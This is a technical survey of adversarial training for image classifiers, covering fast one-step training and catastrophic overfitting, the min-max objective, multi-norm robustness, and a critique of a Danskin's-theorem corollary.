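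For CIFAR-10, "Fast is better than free" added a learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. After 12 minutes of training with ε = 8/255, a uniform random start and a step size of 10/255, the network reached 46.06% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

Wong and colleagues concluded that the method was as effective as PGD training. This holds relative to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different network under a weaker attack. But when Wong and colleagues gave seven-step PGD training the same speed-ups, it reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, so one-step training was nearly six times faster but about 4.6 points less robust.

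### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also identified why earlier one-step training had failed. A network becomes moderately robust at first, then loses nearly all of its robustness to PGD within one or two epochs (passes through the training data). They named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. In tests that used only FGSM, the collapse would have looked like a sudden improvement. Measuring clean accuracy would not reliably reveal the problem either, since Wong and colleagues' collapsed network still classified 85.18% of unaltered images correctly.

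One-step training lowers the loss at a single point, which FGSM finds from the gradient. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust throughout the box, or by changing its gradient so that FGSM finds a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues had already described the second outcome as a degenerate solution of one-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it using the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box, which is 1 if the loss is linear in the box. During the collapse, the similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image carried almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the box.

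A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and after the collapse one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set that filter to zero, the similarity rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

One safeguard that takes little compute is to run a five-step PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stop training when accuracy against the attack drops. Wong and colleagues kept plain FGSM training from failing this way and reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

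### What the random start changes

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM examples contain no changes of a size between 0 and ε, so the network may learn to resist only perturbations at the corners of the box. After a collapse, PGD did tend to find perturbations away from the edges.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples with every pixel's perturbation pushed to +ε or −ε, so the network saw only corners. It reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training on corners was therefore enough, provided that the attack took several steps to choose them.

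They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Suppose ε = 8, the step is 10 and the gradient pushes a pixel upwards. From a start of −2 or higher, which has probability 5/8, the pixel ends at 8. Otherwise it ends somewhere between 2 and 8, where the average squared change is 28. The overall average is

(5/8) × 64 + (3/8) × 28 = 50.5

and its square root is about 7.1, less than the 8 that plain FGSM gives. The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so a shorter step keeps FGSM nearer to the region where it works.

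Their formula gives the typical change for the other step sizes that Wong and colleagues tried. The table sets it beside the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255:

| Start | Step size (/255) | Typical change per pixel (/255) | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| Uniform | 8 | 6.5 | 44.01% |
| Uniform | 10 | 7.1 | 46.06% |
| Uniform | 16 | 8.0 | 0.00% |

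With a step of 16/255, the start is as random as before, but every pixel still ends at the edge of its allowed range. The perturbation is then no shorter than in plain FGSM, and training collapses again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested the shorter perturbation without a random start. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% they measured with random starts. Both runs used early stopping. Full-length FGSM with early stopping gave 36.35%.

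*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that random starts help a network recover once overfitting has begun. In its experiment, training without random starts switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse appeared. The network stayed robust through several collapses, while one-step training with random starts failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Under both explanations, the randomness itself is unnecessary.

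Random starts also only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts moved it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch runs may therefore have been too short to reach it. A larger ε causes the collapse even in short runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and that accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255.

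Perturbation length doesn't explain every result. On ImageNet with ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM training reached 20.6%, while the version with random starts collapsed to 0.1%. They didn't repeat the ImageNet runs over several seeds, so this difference could be chance. A later method, N-FGSM, is harder to reconcile with the length explanation. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), N-FGSM prevents the collapse by using stronger perturbations and omitting the projection, which should make the perturbations longer.

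### Fast training after the uniform start

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient at an image differs in direction from the gradient at a random point in its box. With ε = 16/255, one-step training with this penalty reached 28.88% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.00% for random starts alone and 33.24% for ten-step PGD training. Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Two-step PGD training without the penalty averaged 9.92% at this ε, with large differences between seeds, so a second step doesn't reliably prevent the collapse.

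In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which images cause training to collapse. They grouped the images in each CIFAR-10 batch by the network's confidence in the true class, then doubled the perturbation limit ε from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when high-confidence images got the larger ε, but was prone to collapse when low-confidence images did. Most of the low-confidence images were already misclassified. Their method gives low-confidence images a smaller ε and softens the training labels to avoid reinforcing the network's mistakes. It typically starts each one-step attack from the perturbation left over from the previous training step instead of from fresh noise.

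With ε = 8/255 and a ResNet-18 network, the method reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 45.96% for Wong and colleagues' uniform start. It used about a tenth of the computation of the multi-step methods in the comparison. PGD accuracy probably overstates its robustness somewhat. One of those multi-step methods scored 55.20% under the same PGD attack but only 49.46% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks.

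## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

PGD training attacks each image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version. Mądry and colleagues derive this procedure from a single objective:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss.

### Reading the objective from the inside out

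The inner maximisation holds the weights and the image fixed and finds the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss. The label y stays the same because the objective assumes that no change in S alters the right answer. PGD is one way to search for this maximum.

E denotes the average of these maxima over the data, which is the worst-case loss for a given set of weights. The outer minimisation is the search for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

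Suppose the attacker has only three options: leave the image alone, make change 1 or make change 2. Two networks have these losses on two images:

| | No change | Change 1 | Change 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, image 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Network A, image 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Network B, image 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Network B, image 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

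Ordinary training uses only the first column, where network A has the lower average loss, 0.15 compared with 0.65 for B. The min-max objective uses the last column, where B has the lower loss, 0.75 compared with 1.3 for A. Training on randomly chosen changes would average the loss over all three options, and A would still be slightly lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.62 for B.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in practice too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network on images with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another on images with noise drawn uniformly from between those values. The first misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples and the second 90.4%, while a network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

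The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different change for each image. Against network A, the best choices are change 2 on image 1 and change 1 on image 2. If the attacker had to use the same change on both images, the average loss could be at most 1.05.

### Where the objective came from

Mądry and colleagues trace the formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation, the subject of a 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, applies the same idea to problems with uncertain data. Suppose one supplier quotes 50 but may charge from 40 to 90, and another quotes 60 but may charge from 55 to 70. Robust optimisation favours the second supplier despite the higher quote, because the most it may charge is 70 rather than 90. The range of possible prices is called an uncertainty set,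 and it plays the same role as S.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training in 2014 as minimising the worst-case error, and as learning to play a game against an adversary. For deep networks, though, they trained on an equal mixture of the losses on clean images and FGSM examples. The min-max objective for neural networks in general appeared in two papers in November 2015, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015).

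Both groups considered the inner maximum too hard to find exactly, so they used a linear approximation, and their attacks took only one step. Shaham and colleagues alternated one such step on the images with one training step on the weights, which took roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. They computed 1,203 adversarial examples that all fooled an ordinary MNIST network. A network trained with their L∞ version classified 79.96% of these correctly. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.33%, compared with 99.09% for the ordinary network.

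Those examples came from another network's gradients, so they were a weak test. Huang and colleagues attacked each network using its own gradients, with changes of L2 length 1.5. Accuracy on MNIST was 96.3% for a convolutional network trained with their method, 90.7% for one trained on Goodfellow's mixture, and 51.9% for one trained normally. But the attack took only one step, so it couldn't show how far the true worst-case loss had fallen.

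Mądry and colleagues noticed that the paper by Shaham's group reports 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although an attacker with this limit can turn every image into the same grey square by setting all pixels to 0.5. FGSM can't find that attack because it moves every pixel by the full ε, so a black pixel ends up at 0.7 or, after clipping, at 0. PGD takes smaller steps and can change a pixel by less than the full ε. The new contributions in 2017 were therefore the use of a multi-step attack for the inner problem and experiments suggesting that such an attack solves it well enough.

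### A linear classifier in closed form

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula, so finding it requires no search. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for logistic regression with two classes.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The margin m is y times the score, and it is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which rises as the margin falls, so the attacker wants the smallest possible margin. A change δ adds

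y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ)

to the margin. As in the derivation of FGSM, the pixels act separately under an L∞ limit, and the most that pixel i can take off the margin is ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the pixels gives

worst margin = m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = m − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

If an MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels and every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, the L1 norm of the weights is 784 × 0.02 = 15.68. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower the margin by 1.568, so a margin of 1.2 becomes −0.368 and the classifier is wrong. The loss rises from 0.26 to 0.89. An attacker with ε below 1.2/15.68 ≈ 0.077 could not cause a misclassification of this image. These figures ignore the limits on pixel values, which can only weaken the attack.

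FGSM is exact here because the gradient for pixel i is a positive number times −ywᵢ, which has the same sign everywhere in the box. PGD computes the same signs at every step and ends at the same corner as FGSM. Its extra steps help only when the signs change within the box, as they do in a deep network.

Huang and colleagues extended the formula to other norms. An L2 attacker can lower the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 0.56 in this example. An L1 attacker, for whom the sum of the absolute changes is limited, can lower it by ε times the largest single weight, which is 0.02. Huang and colleagues also proved that the training problem remains convex, so any local minimum is a global one.

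Training can't make a classifier robust just by making its scores larger. In the formula, doubling every weight and b doubles the margin to 2.4, but it also doubles the attacker's effect to 3.136, so the worst margin goes from −0.368 to −0.736. The classifier has to rely on pixels whose values differ between the classes by more than the attacker can change them.

The formula also resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep weights small. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), a logistic regression model trained with strong L1 decay had an FGSM error rate of 43%, compared with 64% for L2 decay. L1 decay would be expected to do better, since the L1 norm determines how far an L∞ attacker can shift the model's output.

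But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, inside the loss, so the penalty's effect fades when the classifier is confident. In the example, an image with a margin of 10 has a loss of 0.00005 before the attack and 0.0002 after it, so the attack hardly affects training. L1 weight decay, by contrast, adds its full penalty however large the margins are. On a deep MNIST network, a decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer kept the training error above 5%, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results.

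### Min-max solutions and saddle points

Mądry and colleagues call their objective a "saddle point problem". The name is imprecise for neural networks, because a min-max problem can have a solution but no saddle point.

A saddle point is a pair of choices, one for the defender and one for the attacker, where neither can do better by changing only their own. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines the same condition as a pure Nash equilibrium between a classifier and an attack. A min-max solution only requires the defender to minimize the worst-case loss, given that the attacker responds afterwards.

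Yu's lecture notes *Minimax* (2021) include a small problem where the two ideas agree. The defender chooses a number w, the attacker chooses z between −1 and 1, and the loss is wz. If the defender goes first, the worst loss is |w|, so the defender chooses w = 0 and the loss is 0. If the attacker goes first, any z other than 0 lets the defender make the loss as negative as they like, so the attacker chooses z = 0. The value is 0 in either order, and (0, 0) is a saddle point.

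If the loss is instead (w − z)², the min-max solution is again w = 0, where the attacker can choose z = 1 or z = −1 and get a loss of 1. But if the attacker had to commit to z = 1 first, the defender would choose w = 1 and bring the loss to 0. The value depends on who moves first, so there is no saddle point.

This example also shows why adversarial training keeps computing new attacks. If the defender trains against z = 1 until w reaches 1, the attacker can switch to z = −1 and get a loss of 4, which is higher than the loss at w = 0. Training to completion on a fixed set of adversarial examples can fail in the same way.

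The linear classifier has a saddle point, as long as training reaches a finite minimum. Suppose that none of the weights is zero there. A small change to the weights leaves their signs unchanged, so the worst-case perturbations stay the same, and the derivative of the loss with those perturbations held fixed is zero at the minimum. This fixed problem is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex, so the weights are the best response to the perturbations. The perturbations are also the attacker's best response to the weights.

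The standard minimax theorems don't apply to deep neural networks, because they require a loss that is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's, and a deep network's loss is neither. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that the game between a fixed classifier and a fixed attack doesn't always have a pure equilibrium.

Randomising can close the gap between moving first and moving second. In the example with loss (w − z)², an attacker who sets z to 1 or −1 by a coin flip makes the expected loss w² + 1. The defender's best reply is w = 0, so the value is 1 whichever player moves first. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies the version for classifiers, where the attacker commits to a distribution of perturbed inputs before seeing the classifier. The value of that game is the lowest risk that any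 classifier can reach, and a defender who randomises over classifiers can get arbitrarily close to it.

Most image classifiers are deterministic, and a white-box attacker sees the trained weights before choosing a perturbation. The min-max order matches this situation, so a good min-max solution would be useful even without a saddle point. Whether training finds such a solution depends on how far Danskin's theorem applies to gradients taken at PGD examples and on how good a proxy the loss is for the error rate.

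### What a small worst-case loss would guarantee

The objective appeals to Mądry and colleagues mainly because, under several assumptions, a small value rules out every allowed attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

For a single image, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, p is above 1/2, so every other class has a lower probability. Therefore, if the true maximum of the loss over S, the set of allowed changes, is below ln 2, the network classifies the image correctly under all of them.

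The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With ten classes, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest equally has a loss of 0.92 but still classifies the input correctly. If the loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the true class has a probability below 1/10, so some other class has a higher probability and the network is wrong.

The objective is an average over inputs, but it also limits how many inputs can have a high loss. Because losses are never negative, an average worst-case loss of r means that at most a fraction r/ln 2 of inputs can have a worst-case loss of ln 2 or more. An average of 0.07 would therefore guarantee a robust accuracy of about 90%, while 0.7 would give no guarantee. The average must also be taken over the inputs the classifier will receive in use. A low average on the training images isn't enough, since a network can fit those images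 much better than new ones.

The hardest premise to check is that the maximum is the true one. PGD returns an allowed change, and the loss there can't exceed the highest loss in the region. It therefore gives a lower bound:

loss found by PGD ≤ true worst-case loss

If PGD stops at a loss of 0.3, the true maximum might be 0.3 or a much higher value, such as 3. Finding a misclassified image proves that the network is vulnerable at that input, but a low PGD loss is only evidence that the network is robust there. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima could exist, although they found none when they restarted PGD.

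The problem is greater in training, which can change the weights in ways that lower this bound without lowering the true maximum, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found a milder case with a multi-step attack. A CIFAR-10 network they trained on PGD examples under an L1 limit withstood that PGD attack reasonably well. When they added other attacks within the same limit, some of which didn't use gradients, its accuracy fell to 7.9%.

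Certified methods compute an upper bound on the maximum loss or on the damage an attacker can do. If the upper bound on an image's loss is 0.6, it is below ln 2, and the network is provably right under every allowed change. A bound of 0.9 doesn't settle whether it is, because the true maximum may be much lower. For the linear classifier, the formula m − ε‖w‖₁ is an exact certificate. For deep networks, which need more work, Maini and colleagues list methods that check a trained network with logic solvers or mixed-integer programming, and others that build a bound into training. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) considers shifts of the whole data distribution instead of a separate limit for each image. PGD training gives no such proof, but as of 2020 Maini's group still considered it competitive with provable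 defences on measured accuracy.

### When the boxes overlap

Even a proof about the true maximum would cover only the perturbations in S, and it would be useful only if those perturbations leave the correct label unchanged.

The grey square shows the problem with making S too large. With ε above 0.5, the network has to give that square the same probabilities whatever the original image was. If ten classes are equally common, no choice of probabilities can bring the average worst-case loss below ln 10. A network that gives every class a probability of 1/10 for every input achieves exactly this value, so it is an optimal solution to the min-max problem but useless as a classifier.

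Smaller limits can cause the same conflict for particular pairs of images. If two images have different labels and no pixel differs by more than 2ε, the image halfway between them is in both boxes. The classifier can give this halfway image only one label, so it can't be robust at both originals. Perfect robustness therefore requires images of different classes to differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel.

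### Several norms at once

A perturbation set can also be too narrow, because protection under one norm may not carry over to another. Two linear classifiers with 784 weights each show why. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 0.56, but in the first, every weight is 0.02 in size, while in the second, one weight is 0.56 and the rest are zero. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the margin by 1.568 in the first case and 0.056 in the second. An L1 attacker who can change one pixel by the full range of 1 can lower it by 0.02 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. Concentrating the weights on fewer pixels protects against many small changes but exposes the classifier to a few large ones.

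Maini and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, all on the 0–1 scale. None of the regions defined by these limits contains another. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives an L1 size of about 92 and an L2 size of about 1.7, both well over their limits. Changing 12 values from 0 to 1 stays within the L1 limit but far exceeds the L∞ limit.

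They also trained networks on the union of the three regions, where the attacker may use any change that satisfies at least one of the limits. The union isn't convex, so a point outside it may not have a unique nearest point inside, and ordinary projection no longer works neatly. They compared three ways around this:

- "Worst of three" runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and trains on the result with the highest loss.
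- "All three" trains on the results of all three attacks.
- Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single attack. At each step it tries an L∞, an L2 and an L1 step from the current point, projects each onto its own region, and continues from the one with the highest loss.

In the last column of the table, an image counts as correct only if every attack under every norm failed. The tests used the first 1,000 test images and ten restarts for most attacks.

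| Training | Clean | L∞ attacks | L2 attacks | L1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ PGD | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 PGD | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained only for L∞ classifies about half of the test images correctly under L∞ attacks, but fewer than one in six when the attacker may also use L1 changes. It does much better against L2 attacks, probably because an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image shifts each value by only 0.009.

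"Worst of three" would solve the min-max problem for the union exactly if each attack found its true maximum. It does worse than MSD, so the quality of the inner search matters even when the objective is right. "All three" minimises a different objective, the sum of the three maxima. It does slightly better than MSD under L2 and L1 attacks but 5.5 points worse under L∞.

On MNIST, with limits of 0.3, 2 and 10, the gap between one norm and the union was wider. The L∞-trained network was 90.3% accurate under L∞ attacks and 3.7% accurate under the union. The MSD-trained network was 58.4% accurate under the union, but 62.7% accurate under L∞ attacks alone. A larger S makes the guarantee broader but harder to achieve. The union of three norms still leaves out rotations and many other changes that preserve an object's identity.

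### Changes that alter the right answer

Researchers have generally assumed that the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 is too small to change an image's correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked a network whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71% and collected the 2,629 altered test images that it misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 then classified these images, and the team members also rated their confidence as low or high.

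The study counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 10,000 test images (7.3%) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, and many of these images clearly showed an object of the wrong class. Others showed no clear object.

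The more widely quoted figure of about 10% comes from a different calculation. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 altered images that the network got right. They then added people's average result on the other 2,629 and estimated human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the ceiling their scaling laws predict for networks.

The 10% figure includes errors that the attack didn't cause. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the clean versions of the same images, which implies they also got at least a tenth of the clean versions wrong. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones that fool a strong network are probably harder than average. The study also acknowledges that three raters from one team are a small sample.

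The number of affected images could be higher, though, because AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, and any effect on people was a side effect. An attack aimed at people might find misleading changes for some of the images that the study counted as valid, or for some of the 7,371 that nobody saw. The 727 images are only the label-changing perturbations that the attack happened to find, so they can't show that the rest of S is safe.

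The min-max objective is wrong when an allowed change turns a picture of a horse into what people see as a deer, because a low worst-case loss requires the network to keep labeling it a horse. The guarantee is then only that the label stays the same, and a network with perfect robust accuracy would disagree with people on such images. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest excluding these invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. They also call for attacks that produce only valid images, but a fixed ε can't ensure this because the perturbation set would have to depend on what each image shows.

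## Whether training on PGD examples lowers the worst-case loss

Each step of PGD training attacks an image, treats the result as fixed data, and moves the weights against the gradient of its loss. But changing the weights can also change which attack is worst. A step that lowers the loss under one attack may raise it under another, and so increase the worst-case loss. To justify ignoring this, Mądry and colleagues rely on a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in a 1967 book on max-min problems in weapons allocation.

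### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and change δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest value of g(θ, δ) over the allowed changes S. The theorem makes three assumptions. S is compact, which for pixel changes means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The loss is differentiable in the weights for every δ. Its gradient ∇g with respect to the weights varies continuously with both θ and δ. Under these assumptions, φ has a slope in every direction h in which the weights can move:

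φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇g(θ, δ)

Here S*(θ) is the set of attacks that maximize the loss at the current weights, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. When several attacks tie, a small move along h can change their losses at different rates. The worst-case loss then changes at the rate of the loss that rises fastest or, if they all fall, the one that falls slowest.

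If there is only one worst attack, δ*, then φ is differentiable and

∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*)

In this case, holding the attack fixed gives the exact slope of the worst-case loss. Take a loss with one weight, g(w, δ) = 2wδ − δ², where w and δ both lie between −1 and 1. The worst attack is δ = w, so the worst-case loss is w². At w = 0.5 its slope is 2w = 1. With the attack held at δ = 0.5, the loss is w − 0.25, whose slope is also 1. If w rises to 0.6, the true worst-case loss is 0.36 and the loss under the old attack is 0.35. If w rises only to 0.51, the two values are 0.2601 and 0.2600. The gap shrinks with the square of the step because the loss is flat in δ at its peak, so a slightly outdated attack is almost as good as the new one.

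Maini and colleagues give the usual reading of the theorem, which is to solve the inner maximisation and then differentiate the loss at the solution. They add that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. There is a more basic difficulty even when the solution is exact.

### Corollary A.2

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary that doesn't require a single worst attack. Let δ̄ be any maximiser of the loss. Their Corollary A.2 claims that −∇g(θ, δ̄), unless it is zero, is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a short enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. The proof goes as follows:

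1. Let h = ∇g(θ, δ̄).
2. By Danskin's theorem, φ′(θ; h) is the largest value of h · ∇g(θ, δ) over all worst attacks δ.
3. Since δ̄ is one of these attacks, the largest value is at least h · h = ‖h‖².
4. If h isn't zero, φ′(θ; h) is therefore positive.
5. So −h is a descent direction.

Lines 1 to 4 are correct, and they prove that the worst-case loss rises along +h. Line 5 doesn't follow. For a differentiable function, the slope along −h is minus the slope along h, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink. The function |w| at w = 0 rises in both directions. Putting −h into Danskin's formula gives

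φ′(θ; −h) = −(the smallest value of h · ∇g(θ, δ) over all worst attacks δ)

A step along −h is therefore guaranteed to lower the worst-case loss only if h · ∇g(θ, δ) is positive for every attack δ that ties for the highest loss, but the proof establishes this only for δ̄.

Suppose attacks A and B both produce a loss of 1, and their weight gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Training on A moves the weights along (−1, 0), which lowers A's loss at a rate of 1 but raises B's at a rate of 2, so the worst-case loss goes up however short the step is. Moving along (−0.1, −1) instead lowers A's loss at a rate of 0.1 and B's at a rate of 0.8, so a descent direction exists, but it is not the one the corollary gives.

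The same argument works when the inner problem is a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which compares adversarial inputs with poisoned models, applies Danskin's theorem to the lowest loss over a set of inputs. The slope of that minimum is the smallest of the slopes at the inputs tied for lowest loss, so the minimum falls if the loss falls at any one of them, whereas a maximum falls only if the loss falls at every tied input.

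### The published refutation

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They point out that a smaller learning rate doesn't help, because the loss rises from the start of the step.

*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher's slides for a talk at the University of Warwick, gives a counterexample to the corollary. It uses the loss wδ from Yu's saddle-point example, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0 and is therefore a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1, and by the corollary, lowering w should lower the worst-case loss, but it raises that loss above 0.

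The example refutes the corollary, but w = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have improved it. The example with attacks A and B is more worrying for training, because there the step fails to make an improvement that was possible.

Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which takes several maximisers into account. Danskin's formula determines the best choice: among all directions of length 1, take the one for which the largest slope over the tied attacks is lowest. When a descent direction exists, this is minus the shortest weighted average of the tied gradients, scaled to length 1. For A and B, the shortest average is

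0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3)

Moving against it lowers both losses at the same rate. Per unit of movement, that rate is about three times the rate at which the slower loss falls along (−0.1, −1). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to language tasks, notes that the best direction depends on all the solutions of the inner problem. Applying the method exactly would require finding every worst attack on every image.

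Latorre and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. The networks in this experiment had smooth activation functions and no BatchNorm, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using statistics from the current batch. PGD training still performed better with ReLU units and BatchNorm, which are standard in image classifiers, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why.

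### Why a wrong step may do little harm

A step that raises the worst-case loss doesn't necessarily stop training from succeeding. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. In that case, the gradient s at any worst attack is a subgradient of φ, which means that for all weights z

φ(z) ≥ φ(θ) + s · (z − θ)

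If φ(z) is lower than φ(θ), then s · (z − θ) must be negative, so a short enough step against s brings the weights closer to z, even if the step raises the loss.

Attacks A and B show this if their losses are linear in the weights and each training step subtracts 0.05 times the gradient of whichever attack's loss is currently higher, starting with A. The first step raises the worst-case loss from 1.00 to 1.10, but after ten steps it is 0.95. Training on one attack at a time still lowers the worst-case loss here, although DDi would lower it more directly. Deep networks aren't convex in their weights, so this example only gives some reason to hope that the same will happen for them.

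How often ties occur is also disputable. Cevher argues that the worst perturbation is typically not unique, because PGD runs from different starting points end far apart with similar losses. But losses can be similar without being tied, and if one perturbation gives even a slightly higher loss than all the others, the loss gradient computed there is the exact gradient of φ at that point.

But real steps have a nonzero length, so a near-tie can matter as much as a tie. Suppose A's loss is 1.00 and B's is 0.99, with the same gradients as before. After a step of length t to reduce A's loss, the losses are 1.00 − t and 0.99 + 2t, so the worst-case loss is higher than before if t exceeds 0.005. Mądry's group reports that final losses cluster, which suggests that PGD solves the inner problem well but also makes such near-ties likely.

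Whether they do damage depends on how much the weight gradients of rival attacks conflict. If B's gradient were (0.8, 0.6), a step against A would also lower B's loss, at a rate of 0.8. Attacks on the same image share a label and most of their pixel content, so their gradients probably point in more similar directions than those of A and B. PGD's good results with ReLU and BatchNorm would be consistent with this but don't establish it.

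### ReLU kinks

Danskin's theorem also requires the loss to have a continuous gradient, and for most image classifiers it doesn't. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, has similar jumps in slope. Mądry and colleagues argue that the set of points where the gradient jumps has measure zero, so training will never encounter them in practice.

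This answer works for a randomly chosen input, but an attack searches for the maximum loss, which can lie on a kink. Consider the loss −|δ − w|, which two ReLU units can produce. For any w inside the allowed range, the loss is largest at δ = w, where the two straight pieces meet. The worst-case loss is therefore always 0, and so is its slope in w. An attack that stops very close to w nearly reaches this maximum, but it gives a weight gradient of −1 if it stops below w and +1 if it stops above, instead of 0.

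### When PGD stops at a poor attack

PGD may also end at a local maximum well below the true one. Mądry and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to a smaller set S′ in which that local maximum is the highest point. If it is the only maximum in S′ and the loss is smooth, the weight gradient computed there is the exact gradient of the worst-case loss over S′. Training with this gradient then lowers the worst-case loss over S′, but not necessarily over the rest of S. If the true maximum lies outside S′, the gradient does not account for the strongest attack.

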